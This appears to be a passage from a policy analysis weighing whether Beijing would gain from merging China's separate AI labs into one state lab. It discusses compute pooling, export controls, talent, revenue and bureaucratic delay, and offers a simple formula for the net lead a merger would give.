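China's separate labs have done well with few chips. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that they narrowed the gap by working more efficiently. American federal agencies accused six of them of training on American models, a practice called distillation, but analysts told Fortune that this was not the only explanation for their progress. Anthropic, which competes with these labs and wants stricter controls on them, attributes their progress to talent as well as distillation and loopholes in the export rules.

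None of these explanations requires a merger, and a merger might remove some of the advantages. The US government could more easily block a single state-run lab than a changing group of private companies from using American models and foreign data centres. This disadvantage would be smaller if the November restrictions work, because the separate labs would already have lost that access.

China's labs have progressed quickly while competing, but that doesn't show that a merged lab would have done worse. The United States leads without having pooled its labs, and AI Futures Project found its top companies only zero to two months apart. This comparison is inconclusive too, because the American companies have so many more chips that duplicating one another's work holds them back less.

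The risk that a merged lab would back a single idea is clearer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers pursuing progress in several directions, partly because they lack chips and partly because of Beijing's priorities. A merged lab could keep rival teams, as China's nuclear programme did for a while with the hydrogen bomb. But each team would need its own share of the chips, which would reduce the gain from pooling.

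AI Futures Project expects many researchers to quit if a government isolates them on a secure base without telephones. This is a guess, though a sensible one. Exit bans would not stop researchers from moving to other industries. Nobody has yet shown that the reported travel limits of 2025 and 2026 caused many researchers to leave.

Secrecy could also slow the labs. Luong argues that China's open ecosystem lets its labs innovate near the frontier despite scarce compute. The labs' record is consistent with this, but they also have talented staff and access to American work, so it is hard to say how much openness contributes. Sharing within a merged lab could replace some of the ideas that labs now get from each other's open work.

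The risk to foreign revenue has somewhat better support. MiniMax reported when it listed in Hong Kong that more than 70% of its revenue came from outside mainland China. A foreign bank might hesitate to send its data to a state-owned Chinese lab. The loss would be smaller for downloaded models. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes American computing infrastructure that helps Chinese models spread, but a cloud company that runs free weights may pay their developer little or nothing. The state could replace lost income more easily than it could replace what a lab learns from demanding customers.

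Bureaucratic control could plausibly slow the pooled labs down, and there is some indirect evidence for this. DeepSeek reportedly lost months on R2 after officials encouraged it to use Huawei's chips, and Chinese fund managers complained in surveys about interference by state investors. The Cairo Review warned that a nationalized lab could fall behind even with privileged access to state compute, but this is untested because no government has nationalized a frontier lab.

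### When pooling would pay off

A merger would bring an immediate gain, a period of disruption and possibly a slower pace afterwards. A simple formula combines the three:

lead after t months = G − D − s × t

G is the gain from extra compute, measured in months of progress, D is the time lost to the reorganisation, and s is the fraction by which research permanently slows. A positive result means the merged lab is ahead of where the best separate lab would have been.

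A gain of six months is close to the generous estimate for a lab as large as ByteDance's. With that gain, if the reorganisation delayed research by three months and research then ran 10% slower, the merged lab would stay ahead for 30 months. If the reorganisation delayed research by six months, the lab would never get ahead. CRRC needed nine months for the formal merger alone. With a gain of only two months, even a very smooth merger would probably do harm. The figures for these losses are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for an AI lab.

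Pooling looks best for a short, urgent project with a known goal, such as copying an American breakthrough that clearly depended on a huge training run. It would also help more if AI systems took over most research, because a lab's compute would then determine how many AI researchers it could run. The state would need enough similar chips in one place and would have to let the engineers run the project.

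Pooling would do the most harm if progress depended on finding new ideas over many years, or if a merger cut the labs off from foreign chips, customers and models. It would achieve little if the United States responded by merging its own labs. AI Futures Project assumed that American compute would stay scattered, and its estimate of a fivefold American advantage suggests that China would fare badly if the United States pooled its compute too.

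Beijing can get part of the benefit of pooling the labs with less risk. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that export controls are pushing planners toward policies for using existing compute more efficiently. Raising a data centre's utilisation from 30% to 60% would double the work it does with the same chips, and no lab would have to close. The state could also lend one lab extra chips for a single large run and leave the others alone. This would still take compute from somebody, but officials could reverse the loan if the run failed.
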